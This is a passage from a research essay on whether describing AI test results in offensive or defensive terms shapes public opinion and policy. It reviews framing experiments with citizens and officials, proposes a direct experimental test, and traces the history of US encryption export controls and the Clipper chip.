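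Offensive framing can also lead to fewer rules, depending on who the attacker is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that countries must drop safety rules to stay ahead of a rival in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned Congress in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, and also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could undermine national security. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, which in July 2023 removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

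Abiri thinks this reasoning makes countries less safe. Even if Abiri is wrong, the prediction needs to specify which attacker a report emphasises. A report that emphasises criminals or terrorists gives a government reason to limit access at home. If the report emphasises a rival state, the same test result can support export controls and lighter regulation of domestic developers.

### When the policy comes first

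Organised interests may choose a description to suit the policy they already want. Because of this reverse causation, offensive framing would tend to accompany restrictions even if the wording had influenced nobody.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that interests have shaped what American policy treats as the weaponisation of AI. The 2023 executive order cited the danger that AI would help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it based its threshold on the computing used in training (10²⁶ operations) rather than on what a model could do in a test. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a framework to control the worldwide spread of advanced chips and trained models. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry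 and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

Gupta and Reddie argue that this happened because officials had never defined weaponisation. Nobody had to show that the danger had fallen before relaxing the controls, so the debate became a negotiation over competitiveness, and "security" became a label for whatever threshold was convenient. They also argue that rules based on computing power give the companies that own the infrastructure more influence over which risks get attention.

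The sequence shows that controls can change quickly without new evidence about misuse. It is weaker evidence about who caused the change, because a new administration with different priorities could have reversed the framework without industry pressure. The dispute was also about computing thresholds, so it doesn't directly show how governments treat reports of test results.

Gupta and Reddie want a definition based on harmful intent or demonstrated capability. A system that can produce attacks on zero-day vulnerabilities would then have a weaponised capability, whatever its developer intended. This would make the rules harder to get around, but they would also describe such systems in offensive terms. A model that finds and tests flaws for maintainers could count as weaponised even if nobody else had access to it.

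The order of events may not show whether a report's wording influenced the preferred policy or the reverse. A licensing bill could predate an offensively framed report in either case, because Kingdon's theory also assumes that the solution existed before the window opened. Better evidence would be a case in which an official had both draft bills available and changed their preference after reading the report.

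An attempt to influence policy through wording may fail because opponents frame the issue differently. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) questioned the common belief that skilled politicians can often redefine an issue that is going badly for them. In a dispute over an AI model, officials may hear the developer describe a threat and a critic describe routine defensive work on the same day. Experiments on competing frames test whether their effects cancel out.

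Specialists may also pay little attention to the wording. Someone who works on software security can look past a report's headline to the number of false alarms and how existing tools scored. Cairney notes that specialist communities conduct most public policy with little involvement from senior politicians, which should limit the effect of framing. But a minister's office or a committee chair may first decide, from a two-line summary, whether the report goes to export-control lawyers or to network engineers. Either group could read it carefully and still recommend the measures it knows best.

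Some officials have evidence other than public reports. Abiri quotes 2025 submissions in which Anthropic urged federal agencies to develop the ability to assess powerful models rapidly, and OpenAI proposed that the government share classified threat intelligence. An official with access to such material might decide on a restriction before the public report appears. Outsiders who see a strict order follow an alarming report could easily overestimate the report's influence. Whoever writes a classified briefing also has to decide whether to put attack or defence first, and researchers outside government will rarely get to read it.

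## Experiments on public opinion

When researchers randomly assign the descriptions people read, nobody can choose a description to suit a policy they already want. Most experiments of this kind recruit members of the public. No published experiment seems to present the same AI test result in both an offensive and a defensive version. The closest ones vary whether people read about AI's benefits or its risks, which danger they read about, or whether a weapon protects soldiers.

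### AI's benefits and risks

A single sentence about AI's promise or danger seems to have little effect on public support for developing it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, told some Americans that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and others that it could mean the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither sentence. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

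Longer texts had larger effects in a May 2024 survey of about 3,000 Americans by researchers at Georgia State University. One group read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length about the harm AI could do in the same areas, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article raised support for development by 0.24 but had no detectable effect on views on regulation.

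Views of the technology therefore changed about three times as much as views on regulating it. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman had detected no change in support for policies, but in this experiment answers to the policy question did change, at least after participants read the negative article.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which weakens the comparison with the control group because that group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the other two, and the removals may partly explain the difference. If impatient readers have different views of AI, removing them could account for some of the measured effect. Each article also covered several subjects, so nobody can tell which of the dangers produced the effect of 0.21.

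Framing can also push support for different policies in opposite directions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) described AI's environmental effects to people in either positive or negative terms. The positive version lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies to adopt AI-enabled technology, while the negative version did the reverse. A survey that asked only about regulation would have missed the change in support for subsidies. The study concerned energy use rather than misuse, but political theories predict a similar pattern for capability results, in which framing mostly affects the kind of policy response. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference, though the gap might be larger between an intelligence agency and a company with a product to sell.

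Knowing more about technology may not protect people from framing effects. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which messages about AI replacing jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

### Which danger the message describes

A report that emphasises a rival state could in theory build support for an arms race. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested something close to this in an experiment published in 2019. All their American respondents read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for uses including autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Some then read one of three short articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms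 race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed respondents' preferences. It reduced agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by 27%, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. None of the articles had a clear effect on support for cooperating with China. One clear effect in six comparisons (three articles and two policy questions) is fairly weak evidence, especially as the article quoting Hawking gave much the same warning and had no clear effect. The nationalist article may have added little because all respondents had already read that an arms race was beginning.

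Emphasising one danger of AI does not necessarily make people forget the others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with short summaries, all about either AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw none.

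The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study, and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third study, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the result.

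By analogy, an offensive report might make people more worried about attacks without lowering their opinion of the model as a repair tool. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies in their second study, but did not report the answers in the main article. Their published figures therefore show changes in beliefs about AI, which may or may not carry over to policy.

Campaigners have tried to find out which danger would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

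Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The weapons messages, which come closest to offensive framing, appealed modestly overall and most strongly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. None of the six themes was about defence.

This method ranks messages against each other but can't measure how much any of them persuades people, because the study had no control group that went without messages. One message has to finish last even if all 18 change people's minds. The low ranking of existential risk is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about it change beliefs.

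### What people want from regulation

An offensive report may not need to persuade many people that AI should have rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and found strong support for regulation in all seven countries. They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, to estimate how much each feature mattered. The proposals prioritized either innovation or safety, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

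People chose roughly 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for the proposals' other two features were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not assign those perceptions at random, so this doesn't show that frightening people would strengthen their preference for safety.

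These answers do not show whether respondents would rather restrict AI, for example by licensing powerful models, or strengthen defences, for example by patching hospital software. Offensive and defensive framing should affect this choice most, and a government could present either policy as putting safety first. The proposals also concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and respondents read a balanced account of benefits and risks before judging them. People with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, so officials may not share the average citizen's view.

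### Evidence from weapons and hacking

The closest research on offensive and defensive framing concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 online experiment in the United States, apparently by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Support was 61% when participants read that the weapons would protect American soldiers and were more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when the weapons were described as offensive and no more effective.

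The 20-point gap is large, but the comparison changed both the weapon's effectiveness and whether it was described as protective. Some people may have supported the weapon because it worked better, regardless of whether it was called protective. The experiment would be more useful for measuring the effect of framing if it had kept effectiveness the same.

Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz had tested only circumstances that favoured autonomous weapons, and had left out malfunctions and civilian deaths. Among respondents who read no extra context, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that the purpose was to see whether this opposition could change, and acknowledged that the participants were a convenience sample rather than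 a representative one. Both agreed that context changes people's answers. Carpenter's objection still seems right if the aim is to measure how much, because testing only favourable circumstances can't show whether alarming details would have moved opinion further than reassuring ones.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a more recent experiment that compared the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that a report's effect depends on which attacker it describes, though supporting a weapon in battle is a different decision from regulating a company at home.

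People who fear AI do not always want to restrain it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggested that some people may see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. The survey did not use random assignment, so some other difference between respondents could explain the pattern.

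Evidence about frightening stories of cyberattacks is weaker. GRECO's *Does Fear Work?* describes how Lawson and colleagues (2016) analysed Twitter reactions to *American Blackout*, a 2013 television drama in which a cyberattack cuts off power across the United States. Some viewers expressed more concern and urgency, although GRECO uses the film to illustrate how frightening people can backfire. The study had no comparison group, and people who tweet during a disaster film do not represent the public well.

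Research on other subjects offers more support for using fear in messages. A meta-analysis by Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. In PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín said that such messages failed in very few circumstances and that the team could identify none in which they backfired. Renaud and Dupuis reviewed the research for cybersecurity specialists in *Cyber security fear appeals* and found more disagreement. But these messages are usually meant to get people to protect themselves, for example by giving up smoking or choosing a better password, which is a different reaction from wanting the government to license an AI developer.

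Opinion polls about a locked iPhone come closer to a dual-use question. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a phone that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, shooting. A way into the phone could help both investigators and hackers. Pew Research Center's interviewers told 1,002 people, in random order, that the FBI considered access important to the investigation and that Apple thought it could compromise other users' security (*February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline*, 2016). *Majority of Americans back FBI in battle with Apple* (2016) reported that 51% sided with the FBI and 38% with Apple.

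Ipsos (2016), polling for Reuters, instead explained Apple's concerns in some detail. It told respondents that the company feared having to help in later cases unrelated to national security, which would make hacking easier. Of those polled, 46% sided with Apple and 35% did not. Apple therefore led by 11 points, whereas the FBI had led by 13 in the Pew poll. iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* attributed the difference to the wording.

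Wording probably accounts for much of the difference, but different organisations ran the two polls, and people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. A third poll, by the *Wall Street Journal* and NBC News, found 42% of 1,200 voters in favour of Apple cooperating and 47% against, according to Fortune (2016). Opinion may therefore have been more evenly divided than either of the first two polls suggested.

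### Competing descriptions and fading effects

Most of these experiments gave each person one side of the argument. A real announcement about an AI model usually attracts critics within hours, so many people hear both. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people read two opposing frames of similar strength, their opinions tended to end up close to what they would have been after reading neither. If one frame was much more convincing than the other, opinions usually moved toward it.

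The effect of opposing messages depends on their timing. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman showed people opposing messages days or weeks apart, and most gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had formed a considered opinion while reading the first message were more likely to keep that opinion. A critic who answers an alarming report the same day might therefore cancel its effect, while one who waits two weeks might have more influence than the report, unless the legislature has already voted.

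Framing effects seem to last longer when people read more. In a 2003 study by Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, the effects of framing on opinions about campaign finance had disappeared after ten days. But Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 that newspaper opinion articles, which give readers reasons as well as emphasis, changed opinions for at least a month.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for policy. If an effect halves every h days, the share remaining after t days is

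2^(−t/h)

The Georgia State experiment measured opinion only once, so it doesn't show how long the 0.21-point rise in support for regulation lasted. Assuming the rise halved every ten days, it would fall to 0.13 points after a week and 0.03 after a month. Assuming it halved every 30 days, it would fall to 0.18 points after a week and about 0.1 after a month. Legislation usually takes much longer than a month, so one report is unlikely to create lasting public pressure by itself. It could matter more during an emergency, when governments act within days, or if the press repeats the same description for months.

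### How to test offensive and defensive wording directly

A direct test could use the invented result with 40 flaws and 10 working attacks. Researchers would write four reports of that result and assign people to them at random.

| | Attack emphasised | Repair emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Complete facts | The headline and first sentence are about the 10 attacks. The full results follow. | The headline and first sentence are about 40 flaws that maintainers could repair. The same full results follow. |
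| Selected facts | The report mentions only the 10 attacks. | The report mentions only the 40 flaws and their repair. |

The full results would include the 60 missed flaws, the score of the best existing tool, the safeguards and who can use the model. Any difference between the two complete reports would come from order and emphasis, because readers would have the same information. The two selective reports are more like real press releases. Let O and D be the average answers after the offensive and defensive reports. The part of the effect that depends on leaving facts out is then

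(O_selected − D_selected) − (O_complete − D_complete)

If the first bracket were large and the second close to zero, publishing the missing facts would probably do more good than rewriting the headline.

Participants would first say whether the government should act at all, then divide 100 points among measures such as licensing developers, restricting access, paying for patches and giving vetted defenders access to the model. The researchers would ask afterwards how powerful people thought the model was, who they thought could use it and whether they thought its safeguards worked, because asking earlier might influence the policy answers. The answers would show whether the wording had changed people's assumptions about matters other than attack and repair.

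A fifth group could read both an offensive and a defensive report, much as some participants in *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) saw competing tweets about AI image generators. The researchers could also interview everyone again after two weeks and after a month, and show half of them the opposite report at the two-week interview. This would measure how quickly the effect fades and whether seeing the opposite report later reverses it.

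The experiment would have to be large. Suppose about half of the participants want the government to act, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two reports then takes about 1,570 people per report. Detecting a five-point difference between the two brackets in the formula takes about 3,140 people for each of the four reports, or roughly 12,500 in total, which is more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments. The fifth group and replacements for people who drop out before the later interviews would add to that total.

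## Experiments and surveys with officials

A direct test of offensive and defensive wording would need about 12,500 people, and the United States has only about 7,300 state legislators. Officials are also busy and hard to recruit, so researchers have mostly given them smaller tests of related questions. Findings about the public may not apply to officials, who have more practice with evidence and can ask advisers, but many of whom have firmer opinions and a party to answer to.

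### Emails to state legislators

The largest of these experiments was about AI policy. Schiff and Schiff (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024) worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email every US state legislator in late 2021. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. The emails offered information about AI and invited legislators to a webinar that December.

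Some emails told a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information in a neutral style, with fact sheets. Schiff and Schiff also varied the subject, with some emails focusing on AI's economic and geopolitical effects and others on its social and ethical ones. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

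Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information raised it about as much. Legislators of both parties were as interested in social effects as in economic ones. Those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were significantly more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

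The 30% is a relative increase, so it could mean that 10% of the control group and 13% of the others clicked on something, or 2% and 2.6%. The control message was also mostly about a think tank, so the increase may only show that legislators would rather read about AI.

The comparison between subjects is more informative about framing. It showed no difference, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. If 10% of legislators engaged and about 2,400 received each type of subject, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the engagement rate.

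Equal engagement doesn't imply equal effects on policy either. A legislator who reads about China may want to fund research, while one who reads about Robert Williams may want to restrict police use of facial recognition, but each would count as one click. Theories of the policy process suggest that framing mostly affects which measure a government chooses, but this experiment measured something closer to whether legislators would look at the issue at all.

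Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive", which seems too strong for a measure of clicks, since attention does not always lead to support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for the childcare policies that advocates want to promote. The lack of a party difference may not be general. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, ran a similar trial with material on behavioural health and found that the effects on engagement depended on party.

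Framing a result as attack or defence may have little effect on whether politicians notice it. In a three-country experiment reported in *What Draws Politicians' Attention?*, Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians are more likely to notice an issue when the message mentions party conflict or political responsibility. Politicians might therefore be more likely to notice a report that names the minister responsible for unpatched hospital computers than one that counts the attacks a model wrote.

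### Gains and losses

The disease problem, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, provides better evidence that wording changes officials' choices. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave it to members of parliament and samples of citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2017). Banuri, Dercon and Gauri gave a version to staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DfID), who prepare policy for others to decide on (*Biased Policy Professionals*, 2019). The parliamentary figures below come from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

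| Group | Chose the gamble when the text described lives saved | Chose the gamble when it described deaths | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 1,557 citizens of the same countries | 36% | 71% | 35 |
| 2,591 World Bank and DfID staff | 22% | 65% | 43 |

Politicians were at least as sensitive to the wording as citizens. The gap was large in Belgium and Canada, but the Israeli result is uncertain because only 29 members took part. Making politicians feel more accountable for their choice had no clear effect. Sheffer and Loewen, in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, also found that the wording changed the risk preferences of 440 local politicians in the United States.

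The two versions in Banuri and colleagues' experiment were not strictly equivalent. The researchers told readers that a disease would infect 12,000 people, but in the version about lives saved they did not say that everyone not saved would die, so some readers may have assumed that many would recover. The researchers thought this would make the gamble more attractive in that version and so shrink the gap, but the versions may still have differed in more than wording.

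They also tested whether discussion reduces the framing effect. At a retreat for DfID economists, 81 people answered alone in the morning, and 39 pairs answered again in the afternoon after talking it over. The gap in answers between the two wordings did not shrink. But both members of each pair had read the same version, so neither could point out that the same numbers could be described differently.

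If these results apply to AI policy, alarming wording may not make officials more cautious. Suppose a minister can either subsidise security repairs that are certain to protect 200 of 600 hospitals, or license AI models, which has a one-third chance of protecting all 600 and otherwise protects none. The minister should be more likely to choose the subsidy if the briefing describes how many hospitals would be protected, and more likely to gamble on licensing if it describes how many would be breached. If the subsidy were the gamble, the more alarming briefing could favour it instead. A real minister would rarely know the odds.

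In the disease problem, a change of wording affects the choices of even experienced officials. But the problem tests equivalence framing, so it can't show how much an official would respond to a headline about attacks on a page that is otherwise about repairs.

### Evidence that conflicts with an official's views

Officials also misread numbers when the subject is political. In a second experiment, Banuri and colleagues showed the same staff a small table of results and asked which conclusion it supported. In one version, the table showed that 223 of 298 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 107 of 128 who did not use it. The larger number makes the cream look good, but only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users.

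When the data were about a skin cream, 65% of staff chose the right conclusion. When the same numbers were presented as data on whether raising the minimum wage had helped the poor, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. Politics may not explain all of this 20-point drop, because the minimum-wage text was also more complicated and described a different kind of study.

The pattern of mistakes is more convincing. Staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than those with neutral views to answer correctly when the data showed that the poor had lost income. Those who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly when the data showed the opposite. Neither opinion made a detectable difference to answers about the skin cream. Accuracy was 12% higher after discussion in pairs, though some of the economists may have done better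 because it was their second attempt.

In 2019, Baekgaard and colleagues found a similar bias among 954 Danish politicians, who tended to misinterpret evidence that contradicted their existing attitudes. Giving the politicians more evidence made them rely on those attitudes more, although the researchers had expected it to weaken the bias.

Publishing fuller results may not solve the framing problem, because officials who have made up their minds may not be swayed much by either the headline or the appendix. An official who already wants to license AI developers could read a page of test scores and notice mainly the working attacks, while a colleague who opposes licensing could notice the flaws the model missed. Fuller results would still help officials who had no strong view, and would give advisers something to check.

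### What officials already believe

Recent surveys give some idea of how many officials have made up their minds about AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American security professionals, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were working or had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and was also a partner in the project. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

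The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks, so those who replied may worry more about AI than their colleagues do. They also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which can favour the options listed first.

A subgroup of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered questions on attack and defence. In the near term, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers, yet 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for cyber defence. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 15 points. Opinion was more one-sided on chemical and biological weapons. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 13 of 25 experts (52%) thought AI helped offence more and three (12%) thought it helped defence more.

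Many of the cybersecurity experts must have held both views, since the two percentages add up to far more than 100. An offensive report and a defensive one would each repeat something they already believed. Framing could also do little to increase their support for regulation, because 93% already wanted some kind of standard. They disagreed about which kind: 36% preferred federal baselines combined with rules for each sector, 31% preferred sector standards, and 26% preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. If framing affects people like these, it would probably affect which kind of standard they prefer.

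IST's press release described two of these results more strongly than its report did. It said that 93% favoured mandatory regulations, but the report used the word "mandatory" only for the option that 26% chose. It also said that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate outside human control within ten years, whereas in the report 33% was the median estimate of the chance of this happening. An official who read only the press release would be misled on both points, but neither error involved offensive or defensive framing.

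Local politicians had less settled views. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and public debate about AI grew quickly, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of how people described it.

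Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of what AI would do, but Democrats were more willing to support rules for it. Persuading both parties that a model is dangerous might therefore leave them divided over what to do about it.

Hatz and colleagues also found that 52% of local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Security professionals raised the same problem, and one told IST that the policy community was "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Officials who cannot assess a test have to rely on someone else's description of it, often the developer's. This is probably the best reason to expect framing to matter in government, although no experiment has tested whether officials who know less about AI respond more to framing.

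### From a click or an answer to a rule

An official can click on an email and worry about its contents without acting, and whole governments can also fail to act on their concerns. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found that broad statements about AI ethics in early US AI policy often failed to become specific policies. Possible reasons include a lack of feasible solutions and limits on what individual agencies can do.

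Rules also usually need the agreement of several people, which can amplify the effect of wording if they all read the same report. Suppose a committee of nine votes on whether to restrict a model, and each member independently has a 45% chance of voting yes after reading a defensively framed report and a 55% chance after reading an offensively framed one. The chance of a majority for restriction rises from 38% to 62%, so a 10-point effect on each member becomes a 24-point effect on the outcome. Real committees often vote along party lines, and the effect would be much smaller if most members had already decided.

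Experiments can get closer to real decisions than questionnaires do. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators briefings on four of them, picked at random. He could then compare legislators' positions on the bills they had heard about with their positions on the others. Researchers could adapt this design to framing by giving some legislators a briefing that began with attacks and others one that began with repairs. Both versions would need to include the same facts, since misleading legislators about a live bill would be hard to justify.

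Zelizer's method would not work for an export-control order or an emergency instruction to a developer. Only a few officials write these, often only once, and some will have read classified assessments. Those assessments can make a public report look more influential than it was, or, if they are reassuring, cancel its effect without outsiders knowing.

A security agency could test framing effects by giving staff with security clearance two versions of an invented briefing, asking them to recommend a response, and publishing only the totals. The recommendations would be hypothetical, but they would come from people who write such recommendations as part of their jobs. Banuri and colleagues drew their samples from the staff lists of the World Bank and DfID, so large public bodies do sometimes let researchers study how their employees make decisions.

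## The record on encryption and hacking tools

No security agency seems to have published a test of that kind, so evidence about real decisions has to come from history. The United States has twice backed away from strict export controls on security technology, each time after a long argument about whether the technology was a weapon or a form of protection. If the argument changed the rules, officials should have adopted a new description before each change, and no other event should explain the timing better. Historians can check this against the officials' memos and published rules.

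### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, almost all of its users were armed forces and governments, and the US government controlled every encryption product as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the State Department had to approve each export sale individually and know who the final customer was, which could take months. The department could also refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get similar equipment from another country. The Commerce Department applied looser rules to civilian goods with military uses, and those rules took foreign suppliers into account.

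Diffie and Landau opposed the controls. Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, and both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems when they wrote their history. Government documents confirm some of their dates, but their account of officials' motives is harder to check.

New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts how Diffie and Martin Hellman showed in 1976 that ordinary people and businesses could communicate securely over modern networks. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) as a defence for its own sensitive but unclassified information, while still controlling encryption as a weapon.

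The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and producing a separate, stronger version for customers at home was expensive. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster export approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so a personal computer of the time that could break a 40-bit message in about a month would have needed about 5,500 years to break a 56-bit DES message.

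The programmer Philip Zimmermann ignored the limit. His email program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used much longer keys and spread over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year, and Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple and the FBI re-enact the ’90s Crypto Wars*, recalls that Zimmermann nearly went to jail. The investigation ended in 1996 without charges or an explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government had not tried to stop it. Diffie and Landau suspect that this influenced the decision to drop the case, since prosecutors would have had to explain why a program was a munition on a disk but not on paper.

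### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and other communications. Federal agencies would hold copies of the keys so that investigators with a warrant could listen. *Clipper Meets Apple vs. FBI* (Schulze, 2017) quotes the announcement, which described encryption as a protection for the privacy of individuals and industry but also as a shield for criminals and terrorists. Officials argued that Clipper would improve privacy.

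The White House had adopted a two-sided description of encryption while most encryption was still classed as a munition, but it did not loosen the export rules. In 1994 it said it would keep restricting exports of the most sophisticated devices because terrorists and drug dealers would use them. Officials could describe encryption as protective and still want control over it, and they used that description to promote Clipper, which had government access built in.

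The Clipper chip failed. Manufacturers sold only 10,000 to 15,000 phones with the chip, mostly to the government, and a poll found that about 80% of Americans opposed the plan. Yet a 1994 law let the government require telephone carriers to build wiretapping into their networks. The administration had cited a similar concern about criminals in both cases. The results probably differed mainly because carriers had to obey the law, while buying a Clipper phone was voluntary.

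Diffie and Landau do see one effect of the emphasis on crime. Most American interception targeted foreign countries, including friendly ones, and this was awkward to defend in public, so officials talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles instead. Having justified access as a police power, they found it harder to ask for the broad, secret collection that intelligence agencies wanted. Their proposals moved towards individual surveillance under court orders, and the intelligence agencies became less enthusiastic about them. If this account is right, describing access as a police power influenced what kind of power the government asked for, as theories of the policy process would predict. However, Diffie and Landau opposed the policy, and their account is an inference. They cite no internal document that shows officials changing a proposal for this reason.

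### The transfer of 1996

In mid-1996 a National Research Council panel published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study that Congress had requested. Thirteen of the panel's 16 members had received security clearances, and many had worked in government, so opponents of export controls expected it to support the administration. But the panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended that companies be able to export DES products easily. Diffie and Landau found no immediate effect on policy.

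President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the Munitions List in November 1996. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), he began with the danger of criminals and foreign adversaries using encryption, then gave three reasons for the move: people increasingly used encryption to protect their privacy, the encryption market mattered to the American economy, and the Commerce Department could control exports without harming national security. Encryption made specifically for military use stayed on the list.

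Moving encryption exports to the Commerce Department changed much less in practice than on paper. The move formally followed the sequence that a reframing theory predicts, since a product that officials now described as civilian went to an agency concerned with trade. But officials would still review exports case by case, for every destination, and the government could return encryption to the Munitions List if the new controls proved inadequate. The State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work. Clinton also added the Justice Department to the agencies that could review applications, according to a White House letter to Congress.

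The Commerce Department's rule in the Federal Register (1996) cited an October plan to help Americans protect their privacy and intellectual property, which included a worldwide system for managing encryption keys. For two years, companies could export DES encryption products fairly freely if they promised to develop key recovery, which would let investigators obtain keys. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that exports were still controlled and that key recovery would create a global surveillance system.

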